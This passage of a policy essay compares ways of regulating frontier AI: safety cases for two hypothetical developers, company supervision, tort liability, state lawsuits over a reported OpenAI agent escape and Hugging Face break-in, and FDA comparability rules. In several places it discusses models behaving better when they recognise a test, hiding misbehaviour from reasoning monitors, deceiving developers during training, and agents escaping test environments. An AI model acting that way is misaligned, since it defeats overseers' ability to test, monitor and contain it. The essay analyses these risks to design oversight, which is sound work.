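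**Safeguards.** Multiplying the failure rates of the refusals and the filter assumes that an attack that beats the refusals is no more likely than any other to beat the filter. A built its filter from an unrelated model, but B built its filter from the same teacher as its main model, so the same odd wording might get past both. Out of 1,000 attempts on B's model, 50 get past the refusals. If the filter misses five of those, the overall rate is 5 in 1,000, as estimated. If it misses 25, the rate is 25 in 1,000. The auditor can find out by running the filter on those 50 attempts, and should do the same test for A, since separately trained models can still share a weakness.

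Both developers must show that their models don't refuse more reliably when they recognise a test. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a monitor that reads the models' reasoning catches 93% of misbehaviour by B's model but only 80% by A's. B can then use the reasoning as evidence, but A can't rely on it as heavily. A therefore also compares versions of its model from before and after training on the written principles, looking for signs that the model learned to refuse attacks in general and not just requests that resemble the test.

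B needs training logs to show that its RL graders didn't reward innocent-looking reasoning and that the auditor's tests never entered training. It also can't examine how its teacher model was trained, so it must either persuade the teacher's developer to answer the auditor's questions in confidence, or test more widely for inherited behaviour and leave a larger margin for error.

A won't change its weights during the six months, so it mainly has to allow for users finding better prompts and tools. B will update its model every three weeks, or about eight times. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a safety case expires once further training exceeds 10% of the compute used in pretraining. That limit is about 2×10^25 FLOP for A and, if B's distillation counts as pretraining, 3×10^24 FLOP for B. If each update used 10^24 FLOP, B would reach its limit after three updates and A after 20. Neither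 limit measures how much the model has changed, so it would be better to repeat the main tests after each update and reopen the case if the results get worse.

| Sub-claim | What both developers can share | What depends on the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability** | The simulated attack and the scoring | How testers bring out hidden ability |
| **Safeguards** | Attacks on the refusals and the filter together | Whether the model and filter have a common origin |
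| **Behaviour outside the tests** | Unseen tests and checks on real use | Readable reasoning, earlier versions, training logs, the teacher's history |
| **Changes over six months** | Repeated tests and a limit on how much results may worsen | How often the developer updates, and by what method |

The developers could also make a simpler case by assuming that every attacker who gets past both safeguards will succeed. They then wouldn't have to prove anything about ability, but the rate would be 0.05 × 0.10, or 5 in 1,000, which is too high. A filter that missed only 4% of attempts would lower it to 2 in 1,000, just within the limit. In general, the more a case depends on safeguards outside the model's weights, the less it depends on how the developer trained the model.

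Unfortunately, that option may not last. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely more on trustworthiness arguments as models become more powerful, and these are the arguments for which A and B needed the most different evidence. So safety cases from different developers will probably become harder to compare as the stakes rise.

### A template for any pipeline

Older industries could write safety cases around stable designs and known ways of failing. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that modern AI has neither, and proposes reusable templates that can draw on many kinds of evidence, from test results and expert opinion to studies of a model's internal workings. The example of A and B suggests a template for developers with different pipelines:

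1. **Claim.** The regulator sets the wording and the limit, and they are the same for every developer.
2. **Setting.** The developer states who can use the model, with which tools and safeguards, and for how long.
3. **Shared tests.** Every developer takes the same tests of ability and safeguards, including at least one test of all the safeguards working together. Developers may not train on these tests.
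4. **Link to training.** For each result, the developer explains why its training gives reason to expect the same result in real use. It chooses the evidence and shows it to the reviewer in confidence.
5. **Unknown parts.** The developer lists anything it can't inspect, such as a teacher model or bought data, and says how it has allowed for this.
6. **Doubts.** An outside team adds its best reasons for thinking that each sub-claim is false. The developer answers them and says what finding would make it withdraw the claim.
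7. **Expiry.** The case lapses on a set date, or earlier if repeated tests or real incidents cross a stated limit. Compute doesn't decide this.

The first item departs from current frameworks, in which developers choose their own thresholds. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues instead that the regulator should set the acceptable level of risk and the developer should prove that it stays below that level.

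The template also helps with a disagreement about whether parts of safety cases should later become fixed rules. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to turn them into hard standards where they can, which fits Schuett and colleagues' plan to add rules over time. Feakins and colleagues reply that safety cases exist to avoid rigid standards. Both sides can be right about different items. Regulators could turn the shared tests into fixed rules fairly soon, but a fixed rule about the link to training would bring back the problem of prescribing a method.

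This approach has drawbacks. Buhl and colleagues point out that safety cases are harder for the public to scrutinise than rules, that reviewers may apply different standards, and that a weak case might pass because the review is subjective. They also find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. Developers would also have to reveal more about their training, at least to the reviewer, than a test of the finished model would require.

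The burden wouldn't be equal. B would have to write more than A about its teacher, its filter and its updates, while A would have to work harder to show that its model isn't just behaving well for the test. But each developer's extra work comes from what it can't yet show, and each can reduce that work without giving up its method. B, for example, could choose its next teacher from a developer willing to open its training records to an auditor.

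## The case for regulating the company or the harm instead of the model

Reviewing a safety case properly takes detailed knowledge of how the developer trained its model. Two groups of proposals are meant to work without that knowledge. In the first, regulators would supervise the developer as an organisation, much as they supervise banks. The second relies on general law, such as liability and consumer protection, which covers harmful conduct whatever technology a company uses.

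### Supervising the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample statute covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development for broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Legislators could choose a figure other than the illustrative $1 billion, or count only spending on compute. The state laws already have a revenue test, but they combine it with a compute threshold, which Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a poor proxy for risk.

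Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly argue that frontier AI is more like banking than like drugs, because developers keep changing their products and have to monitor them continuously to keep them safe. American law mostly regulates drugs one at a time, since what a manufacturer does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail, so regulators supervise the bank.

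Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A spy could steal an important algorithm, or a badly vetted employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone, such as a highly capable agent without hazardous biological knowledge and a weaker model with that knowledge. A rule about the properties of individual models would not cover these dangers.

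The lightest version of the law would require a developer to disclose its riskiest activities and any dangerous capabilities it found. A stricter law could require a risk management plan, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences, continuous inspections and security clearances for staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between these, partly because they may disagree. Their proposal therefore settles only which companies the law covers, and legislators would still have to choose between requiring tests, training steps and plans.

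Regulating the company would remove the need to decide when an update becomes a new model. The state laws leave Developer B to decide which of its frequent updates need a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that each developer could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm. Developers A and B could both report every three months, for example.

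The same duty covers models that a company keeps for its own use. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model internally to make money on financial markets. The risk depends partly on the staff, strategies and other systems around the model, so a regulator has to look at the whole operation. A duty to report on everything in training would have covered the experimental models behind the Hugging Face break-in, though a quarterly report wouldn't have stopped an attack that lasted two and a half days.

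The supervisor need not be a government agency. Lawfare has published a design for a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. The executive branch is actively considering the idea. Developers could appeal the organisation's decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, or the body to stifle the industry. The article proposes addressing both concerns by designing the organisation's governance carefully.

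### When a small company has a strong model

However, company size is a poor guide to danger. Suppose company A spends $4 billion a year on R&D and company B spends $600 million, because starting from a distilled model saved B most of the cost. Their models are about equally capable, but a rule with a $1 billion R&D threshold covers only A. This gives companies a reason to distil, even if distillation appears nowhere in the rule. Lowering the threshold to $500 million would cover B, but it might also cover companies whose models are much less capable.

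*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* explains that large pretraining runs needed scarce compute and energy, so regulators could track which companies were scaling up by tracking those resources. This approach becomes less reliable if methods that need less compute and energy work nearly as well.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread to models far behind the frontier, and that their approach might then be inadequate. They argue that it would still be necessary, because the companies with the most advanced models would pose distinctive risks, such as models that deceive their developers during training. If only a manageable number of smaller companies had dangerous models, a second set of company rules could cover them. If there were too many, they admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on who may use or possess powerful models would threaten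 personal liberty, and might not work without intensive international cooperation.

Evasion is easier to handle when rules apply to the company instead of the model. A company could split its R&D among affiliates to keep each one below the trigger, but courts and regulators already see through similar tricks in banking, bankruptcy and labour law. With so few frontier developers, the attempt would probably be obvious.

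The size objection seems to matter more for some harms than for others. Spending is a reasonable guide to which companies might lose control of hundreds of experimental agents, since running them is expensive. It is a much worse guide to which models could help someone make a biological weapon, because a cheap distilled model may have learned the relevant knowledge from its teacher model.

### Making developers pay for harm

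Liability needs no size threshold, because tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, already requires companies of every size to take reasonable care. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should go further and treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Developers would then be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm their AI caused even if they had been careful.

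This is about as technique-neutral as a rule can get. As under an outcome-based rule, the developer chooses how to prevent harm, and the court doesn't have to judge how the model was trained. The trial would mainly be about whether the model caused the injury.

But some harms are too large for a developer to pay for. A company with $50 billion in assets could pay at most 5% of the damages for a $1 trillion catastrophe, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other 95%. Weil proposes charging developers earlier, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse.

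Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost is $100,000 for the accident and $1 million for the catastrophe. With ordinary damages for the accident, the developer's expected liability would be only $100,000. If the court added $100 million in punitive damages, the developer would have a 1% chance of paying them, which would raise its expected liability by $1 million, the expected cost of the catastrophe.

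Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Victims would be more likely to receive compensation, and the insurer would have its own reason to check the developer's safety.

Both ideas need numbers that nobody has. A court would have to estimate the one-in-a-million chance, which is the same kind of estimate that makes risk thresholds hard to use. Insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are no past AI catastrophes. Punitive damages also need a smaller accident to come first, so they do nothing about a catastrophe that happens without one.

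Harm can be hard to trace as well. Suppose someone plans an attack with B's model, using knowledge the model learned from its teacher. B and the teacher's developer could blame each other, and the victims might never learn that either model was involved. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by the drug DES, which their mothers had taken, often couldn't tell who had made the pills. The court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their market share. That solution is harder to apply to AI because the pills shared a formula and AI models don't. It would be hard to justify making a developer pay for an attack that its own model would have refused to help with.

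### Regulating uses and strengthening defences

Legislators could also write rules for particular uses, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, as Wang, Barocas and colleagues prefer. Koonin (2026), of the Hoover Institution, thinks regulating AI applications within a country is broadly feasible and already under way, but that traditional regulation works less well for frontier development, partly because compliance is hard to verify.

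Ball and Ramakrishnan object that users can rarely detect or fix a dangerous trait that a model acquired in training. If a model might blackmail its user, regulating the user makes little sense. Rules on uses can also be very burdensome. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on uses work best when legislators can foresee the use, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI choosing to use them that way.

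Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on preparing the rest of society. They want a broad set of defences, and alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one of them. They call resilience the most neglected defence. They also argue that existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform.

Resilience doesn't depend on how anyone trained a model. A hospital that patches its software quickly is harder to attack whichever model the attacker uses, including one that no regulator has heard of. Resilience therefore helps in the cases that company rules and liability handle badly, and Ball and Ramakrishnan also recommend massive investment in it if dangerous abilities spread. However, Kapoor and colleagues expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI capabilities, which would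 delay these defences. It should also delay some harmful uses, but a criminal gang can probably adopt a new tool faster than a hospital can.

### The FTC inquiries and California's lawsuit

American officials are testing how far general law reaches. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC didn't need a new AI law for this, though a subpoena doesn't mean that either company broke the law.

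California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

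To prove deception, the state has to compare OpenAI's promises with its practice, so a company that promises less faces less legal risk here too. The nuisance claim can protect people who never used OpenAI's products or read its promises, and it doesn't require a catastrophe. Hugging Face reported that the intruders accessed five customer datasets, so the case will test whether a court will act on a warning of greater harm.

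According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. The total is hard to predict because a court could count violations differently, but the orders may well matter more than the money.

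In a statement quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI has a point about equal treatment, because a judge's order would bind only the defendants. If the order required OpenAI to isolate its test environments in a particular way, OpenAI would in effect have to follow a process rule that its competitors did not.

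The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. A standing duty to report, like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, should give officials more of this information without their having to dispute each document.

### Why courts end up examining training

California's case already involves training. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while experimenting with and training its models. A judge may have to decide whether OpenAI had a good reason to do this, since testers often have to turn off a model's refusals to find out what it can do.

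In a negligence case, a court can hardly avoid such questions. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a state lawsuit that includes negligence alongside strict liability, deceptive practices and public nuisance. Negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a company was careless if it skipped a precaution for which

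cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data costs $2 million, and the possible harm is $500 million. For developer A, the filter would reduce the probability of harm by one percentage point, which lowers the expected harm by $5 million. Developer B's model learned mostly from a teacher model, so the filter would reduce the probability by only a tenth of a point, which lowers the expected harm by $500,000. Skipping the filter was therefore careless for A but not for B. The same cost-benefit test applies to both and doesn't require any particular technique, but the court can't apply it without examining both pipelines.

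This is arguably fairer than making both developers buy the same filter. But the examination happens after someone has been hurt, and the judge may have to rely on experts paid by the two sides. Courts also treat common industry practice as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. A developer with an unusual method may decide that copying its competitors is safer, and liability would then favour the common method even though no legislator chose it.

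Ball has separately proposed that licensed private bodies certify developers, and that certified developers be protected from claims over customers' misuse. As *Liability for misuse of models* explains, Ball means this to be temporary, until there is more evidence about real-world risks. Under this proposal, a specialist body would make the judgement instead of a court, but it would probably still want to know how the developer trained its model.

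Under strict liability, a court doesn't have to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, but it may still have to examine how the developer trained the model. The punitive damages Weil proposes depend on how likely a catastrophe was, and that may depend on the training. Insurers would have similar questions when setting a premium, but unlike a court, they can ask before anything goes wrong and refuse to cover a developer that won't answer.

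## When medicines regulators test the product and when they inspect the process

Medicines regulators, like insurers, can turn a company away before anything goes wrong, and they examine both the product and how the company makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) won't approve a new drug without evidence from trials in people. It can also block a drug because of problems at the factory, even if every sample has passed testing. How much the FDA relies on each kind of evidence depends mainly on how well tests of the finished product predict how the drug will affect patients.

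### Testing the drug and inspecting the factory

Both requirements come in large part from a 1962 US law that required companies to prove that new drugs work and to follow good manufacturing practice. Congress passed it after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States.

Companies usually test a drug in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take it so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, researchers give it to a larger group of patients and look for signs that it works. In phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. These trials measure the drug's effects on people, and the FDA can approve a drug that works even if nobody knows why.

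But a trial tests only the pills that the patients took. The company may make millions more, and good manufacturing practice is meant to keep them the same. It covers equipment, staff, suppliers, records and laboratory checks. American law treats a drug as adulterated if the factory broke these rules, even if no one has found a fault in the drug. Companies must also validate each manufacturing process, which means showing with data that it reliably produces an acceptable product, and must keep monitoring the process afterwards.

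Testing samples from each batch of an injectable drug isn't enough to show that the batch is sterile. A sterility test uses up the vials, so a laboratory typically tests about 20 from a large batch. If 1% of the vials are contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so the batch would usually pass. The normal target is at most one contaminated vial in a million. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the laboratory would have to test about three million vials and find no contamination.

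Manufacturers rely instead on their knowledge of how heat kills microbes. Suppose each vial starts with 1,000 heat-resistant spores, and each minute of steam kills 90% of those that remain. After three minutes, an average of one spore per vial survives, and after nine minutes, one per million vials. Engineers can measure the early part of this decline and extrapolate the rest, so a record of time and temperature is better evidence of sterility than the sterility test. Regulators let some manufacturers skip the test for this reason.

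Frontier AI has the same problem with rare failures, but it has no equivalent of the kill rate. Nobody knows how much another week of safety training reduces the chance of a catastrophe. An inspector could confirm every step of a training run and still not know how much risk remained.

### Why pills are easier to copy than proteins

An aspirin molecule has 21 atoms, and a chemist can check that they are all in the right place. A company that wants to sell a generic version of a pill therefore doesn't have to repeat the original trials. It shows that its pill has the same active ingredient in the same strength, then usually gives both versions to volunteers and measures the drug in their blood. For both the peak level and the total exposure, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of generic to original must normally fall between 80% and 125%. A generic with an average ratio of 88% and an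 interval from 79% to 98% fails, even though its average is within the limits.

A generic drug company doesn't need to know how the original company makes its pill. But its own factory still has to follow good manufacturing practice, because one successful comparison with the original pill is weak evidence about next year's batches.

Biological medicines are much harder to copy. An antibody has more than 20,000 atoms. The living cells that make it attach sugar chains that vary from one molecule to the next, so a single vial contains a mixture. That mixture depends on the cells, their nutrients, the temperature and the purification. People in the industry long said that "the process is the product". They couldn't measure the mixture completely, so the safest way to get the same medicine was to make it in the same way.

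The anaemia drug Eprex shows why regulators were cautious. In 1998 its manufacturer replaced a stabilising ingredient in the version sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, well over a hundred patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells. Scientists still disagree about the cause. One theory is that the new ingredient drew chemicals out of the rubber stoppers in the syringes.

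### How a manufacturer changes its process

Manufacturers of biological medicines still change their processes often, for example to make larger quantities, and repeating every trial after each change would be impractical. Regulators and drug companies agreed on an alternative through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines. Under FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), the manufacturer compares the products made before and after the change. They need only be "highly similar", not identical, but the manufacturer must know enough to predict that any differences won't make the medicine less safe or effective.

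The manufacturer first works out what the change could affect, then chooses tests and sets criteria for how similar the products made before and after the change must be. If the products meet the criteria and the tests are good enough, no new trials are needed. If the tests could have missed an important difference, the manufacturer should consider more tests or studies in animals or people. If it finds a difference that might be harmful, more laboratory work is unlikely to settle whether it is, so the manufacturer should consider going straight to studies in animals or people.

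Much of the detail in Q5E concerns how a passing result can mislead. The tests a manufacturer runs on every batch are generally not enough, because they confirm routine quality and don't fully describe the product. The manufacturer may need to test important properties with several methods based on different physical or biological principles. A new production step may need a new test. A result that passes but departs from the historical trend may need investigation, and the manufacturer should also look for drift over a series of changes. Q5E covers only changes made by a single manufacturer that can compare the old and new products directly.

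Two other ICH guidelines give manufacturers more freedom if they understand their processes well. Q8 describes "quality by design", in which a manufacturer studies how its materials and settings affect the product. It can then propose a "design space", a range of combinations shown to give acceptable quality. Once a regulator has approved the range, moving within it doesn't count as a change. Q12 adds "established conditions", the parts of an application that are legally binding because the product's quality depends on them. The manufacturer must get approval for the riskiest changes to these conditions and notify the regulator of others, but it can manage changes to the rest of the process itself. A manufacturer that understands its process better may have fewer established conditions, and some of them can cover a step's output instead of how the manufacturer runs the step.

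For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress wrote this power into law in December 2022. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: the specific changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the updated version, which the FDA issued in August 2025.

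For example, a company that sells software for spotting skin cancer might plan to retrain it every month on pictures from new cameras. Its plan could require each version to catch at least 92% of cancers in a separate set of test images. The company can release any version that meets this threshold without asking the FDA again. Releasing a version that falls short would break the plan, and the FDA could treat the device as adulterated and seek a seizure or an injunction. The plan can also cover software that updates itself.

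The law also prevents manufacturers from using a device altered by a string of small, unreviewed changes as the baseline for a new one. Manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device had a change plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, which has none of the planned changes.

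### Why the FDA wants fewer biosimilar trials

A biosimilar is another company's version of a biological medicine. Its maker can't use Q5E because it doesn't have the original manufacturer's process or records, so it has to compare the finished products. The FDA also used to expect a comparative efficacy trial, in which patients take either the original or the copy, but in October 2025 it issued draft guidance saying it would no longer routinely ask for one. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* (2025) explains that laboratory comparisons, blood-level studies and checks for immune reactions should generally be enough for therapeutic proteins.

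The main reason is better measurement. The FDA now thinks laboratory analysis will often be more sensitive than a trial. Suppose a flaw reduces the share of patients the copy helps from 60% to 58%. A trial would need about 9,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while a laboratory might find the flaw in the protein directly.

Mondaq's *FDA Proposes to Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars* quotes the conditions the FDA sets. Both products must come from clonal cell lines (cells descended from a single cell), be highly purified and be suitable for thorough analysis. Scientists must generally understand how the measured properties relate to the medicine's effect on patients. A blood-level study must also be feasible and relevant.

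In March 2026 the FDA published another draft guidance, this one to reduce blood-level studies. Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026) reports that the change could save about $20 million per medicine, and that an efficacy trial costs about $24 million and takes one to three years. FDA Law Blog's *PK Studies in the Crosshairs* cites a much higher FDA estimate, that reducing efficacy trials could save up to $150 million and two to four years.

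Biosimilar companies want laboratory analysis to be the "new default", according to *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (Eglovitch, 2026). The trade group for companies that develop original medicines disagrees. Both sides have a lot of money at stake.

The FDA is replacing one test of biosimilar products with a more sensitive one, and the factory rules still apply. It had years of evidence to support the change. RAPS's *FDA proposes major change to biosimilar PK study* attributes the change to what regulators learned from reviewing biosimilars, and The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Updated Guidance on Biosimilar Development* reports 82 approvals. AI regulators have no comparable set of cases for checking whether test scores predicted serious harm.

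### The heparin that passed its tests

Better measurement helps only if someone measures the right thing. Heparin is a blood thinner that manufacturers extract from pig intestines. In late 2007, American dialysis patients began having severe allergic reactions, and most had received heparin from the company Baxter. In March 2008 the FDA identified a contaminant, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a modified form of a common dietary supplement. An FDA official told congressional investigators that the contaminant cost about $20 a kilogram to make, compared with $2,000 for crude heparin, according to the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008).

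The contaminated heparin had passed the standard tests. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* explains that laboratories mainly measured how well a sample prevented clotting and assumed that contamination would weaken this effect. But this contaminant also prevents clotting. A later analysis, *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants*, concluded that someone had deliberately added such contaminants early in production.

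Checks on the process failed too. In 2004 Baxter applied to switch from an ingredient plant in Wisconsin to a new one in Changzhou, China. An FDA employee picked a plant with a similar name from a drop-down menu. The agency decided that plant didn't need an inspection, so it didn't inspect the right one. Baxter audited the new plant in September 2007, found problems, and was satisfied with how the plant dealt with them. Five months later, FDA inspectors found that the plant couldn't show that its process removed impurities and didn't have adequate checks on its suppliers. The FDA then blocked the plant's exports to the United States.

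GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *Food and Drug Administration* (2010) that the FDA had not inspected any Chinese heparin company in the 20 months before the crisis, although contaminated heparin had been in circulation since at least May 2006. During the crisis, two Chinese suppliers refused to give inspectors full access, but the FDA classified both inspections as needing no action. According to PBS (2008), the agency inspected only 11% of more than 3,200 registered foreign ingredient makers in 2007.

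The House staff linked at least 81 deaths to the contaminated heparin, but GAO says the FDA couldn't establish that the heparin had caused any particular death, partly because many of the patients were already seriously ill.

Inspections have limits too. The House staff accept that an inspection in 2004 would not have detected a contaminant in the 2007 supply. It might have exposed the plant's other weaknesses. Reports from hospitals revealed the problem, and scientists then found the contaminant with methods that examine a molecule's structure, such as nuclear magnetic resonance. Those methods worked because they didn't depend on clotting. A regulator that relies on a single AI grader is as vulnerable as the laboratories that relied on clotting tests. Developer B, with its unexamined teacher model, is much like a drug company that doesn't know its suppliers.

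### How well the comparison fits frontier AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has called for an FDA-style approval system (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who wrote a history of the FDA, examined the idea with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out a minimum of experiments and the government bases its licensing decision partly or wholly on the results.

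Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple copy of the FDA would work. The product is hard to define when developers and their customers keep modifying it. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of the worst harms, which may also spread beyond the people who use the model. Responsibility is divided among many companies. They think better tests and experience with other AI rules could reduce some of these problems.

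*Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes requiring two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment, but says governments should make several preparations first. The approval before training would address a danger that drugs don't pose, since a drug can't break out of the laboratory during a trial the way OpenAI's agents did.

Critics of approval, such as Ball and Ramakrishnan, would rather have a regulator supervise the company. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, says the industry and the administration could soon agree on something like FINRA, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers.

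Parts of the medical system still have rough equivalents in AI.

| In medicine | Nearest equivalent in frontier AI | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Dose** | How much computing power and how many tools a user can give the model | The user chooses the dose, but other people may suffer the harm |
| **Trial population** | A sample of conversations, tasks and attacks | Patients don't try to make a drug dangerous, and a drug can't recognise a trial |
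| **Batch** | A new version of the weights and safeguards | Copies of the weights are identical, so a flaw in one is in all of them |
| **Approved use** | The use stated in a safety case | People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything |
| **Comparability study** | The same tests on the old and new versions | Nobody knows which scores predict a catastrophe |

Success rates in simulated cyberattacks rise as testers give a model a larger budget, so a tester could plot success against budget much as a pharmacologist plots response against dose. But doctors can use a drug trial to predict how future patients will respond because human bodies have a lot in common. There is no similar reason to expect next year's attackers to resemble this year's testers.

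Comparability studies seem the most useful part to borrow. They are easier for AI in one respect, because old drug samples deteriorate but a developer can keep old weights indefinitely and run both versions as often as it likes. The FDA's second condition for dropping biosimilar trials is harder for AI to meet. Scientists generally understand how an antibody's measured properties relate to its effect on patients. With AI, it is fairly clear what it means if attackers get past a model's refusals more often, but a small change in how the model reasons may mean nothing or a great deal.

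### A comparability duty for training pipelines

A regulator could turn this into a duty for any developer that changes its training, its weights or its safeguards:

1. *Before a developer releases a changed model or gives it new permissions inside the company, it must compare the model with the last version that the regulator fully reviewed.*
2. *The developer describes the old and new training side by side, in confidence. It lists what the change could affect and names any new teacher model or outside source of data.*
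3. *Both versions take the regulator's standard tests and extra tests for the effects on the list. The developer sets the largest acceptable differences before it sees the results, and uses at least two kinds of test for each serious risk.*
4. *If the differences are within the limits, the developer may go ahead. If the tests could have missed something important, it must study the change further, for example through a small, closely monitored release. If a difference exceeds its limit, the developer must write a new safety case.*
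5. *The regulator may approve a plan for a series of similar updates in advance. A change outside the plan needs its own comparison.*

The first clause matters most for Developer B, because B updates frequently. In its safety case, B estimated that 1.5 in every 1,000 attacks would succeed, against a limit of 2. If each update is compared only with the one before, and may be up to 10% worse, the rate could pass the limit at the fourth update and reach 3.2 by the eighth, even though every update passed its comparison. If B has to compare each update with the reviewed version instead, the rate can't go above 1.65.

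Testers couldn't measure such a small rise by running complete attacks. They would need about 1.1 million attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1.5 to 1.65 in 1,000. Testing the safeguards separately would be more practical. Detecting an increase from 5% to 5.5% in how often attackers get past the refusals takes about 31,000 attempts on each version, which an automated attacker could make.

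Developer A's yearly model will probably differ too much from the last one to count as comparable, so A will need a new safety case each time. B makes many comparisons that each take little work, and writes a new case only when something important changes, such as its teacher model. The regulator should treat a new teacher as a reason to look at the supplier, as the FDA was supposed to do with Baxter's new plant. The two developers' workloads differ because of how much their models change, not how many FLOP they use.

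The duty would go further than the EU Code of Practice's shortcut for "similarly safe or safer" models, because it would require new tests for each kind of change and cover models that only the developer's staff use.

The most serious objection is that drug manufacturers change a process while trying to keep the product the same, but AI developers change training to get a better product. Q5E notes that a significant improvement may mean that two products are no longer comparable. Under a strict version of the duty, almost every useful update would fail. The limits should therefore apply to dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, so that a model could get much better at translation without a new review. Useful and dangerous abilities can't always be separated, though, because an update that makes a model better at programming will probably make it better at cyberattacks too. A new safety case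 then seems justified, even if the developer only meant to improve the model's programming.

A regulator could also vary the limits by use. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI considers how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach in principle. Similarly, an agent that can run commands on a company's servers should have tighter limits than a model that only drafts text. Urgent repairs need an exception. A developer that discovers a way around its safeguards could release a fix at once, before finishing the 31,000 test attacks, and complete the comparison within a week.

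## How aircraft software is certified when testing cannot show enough

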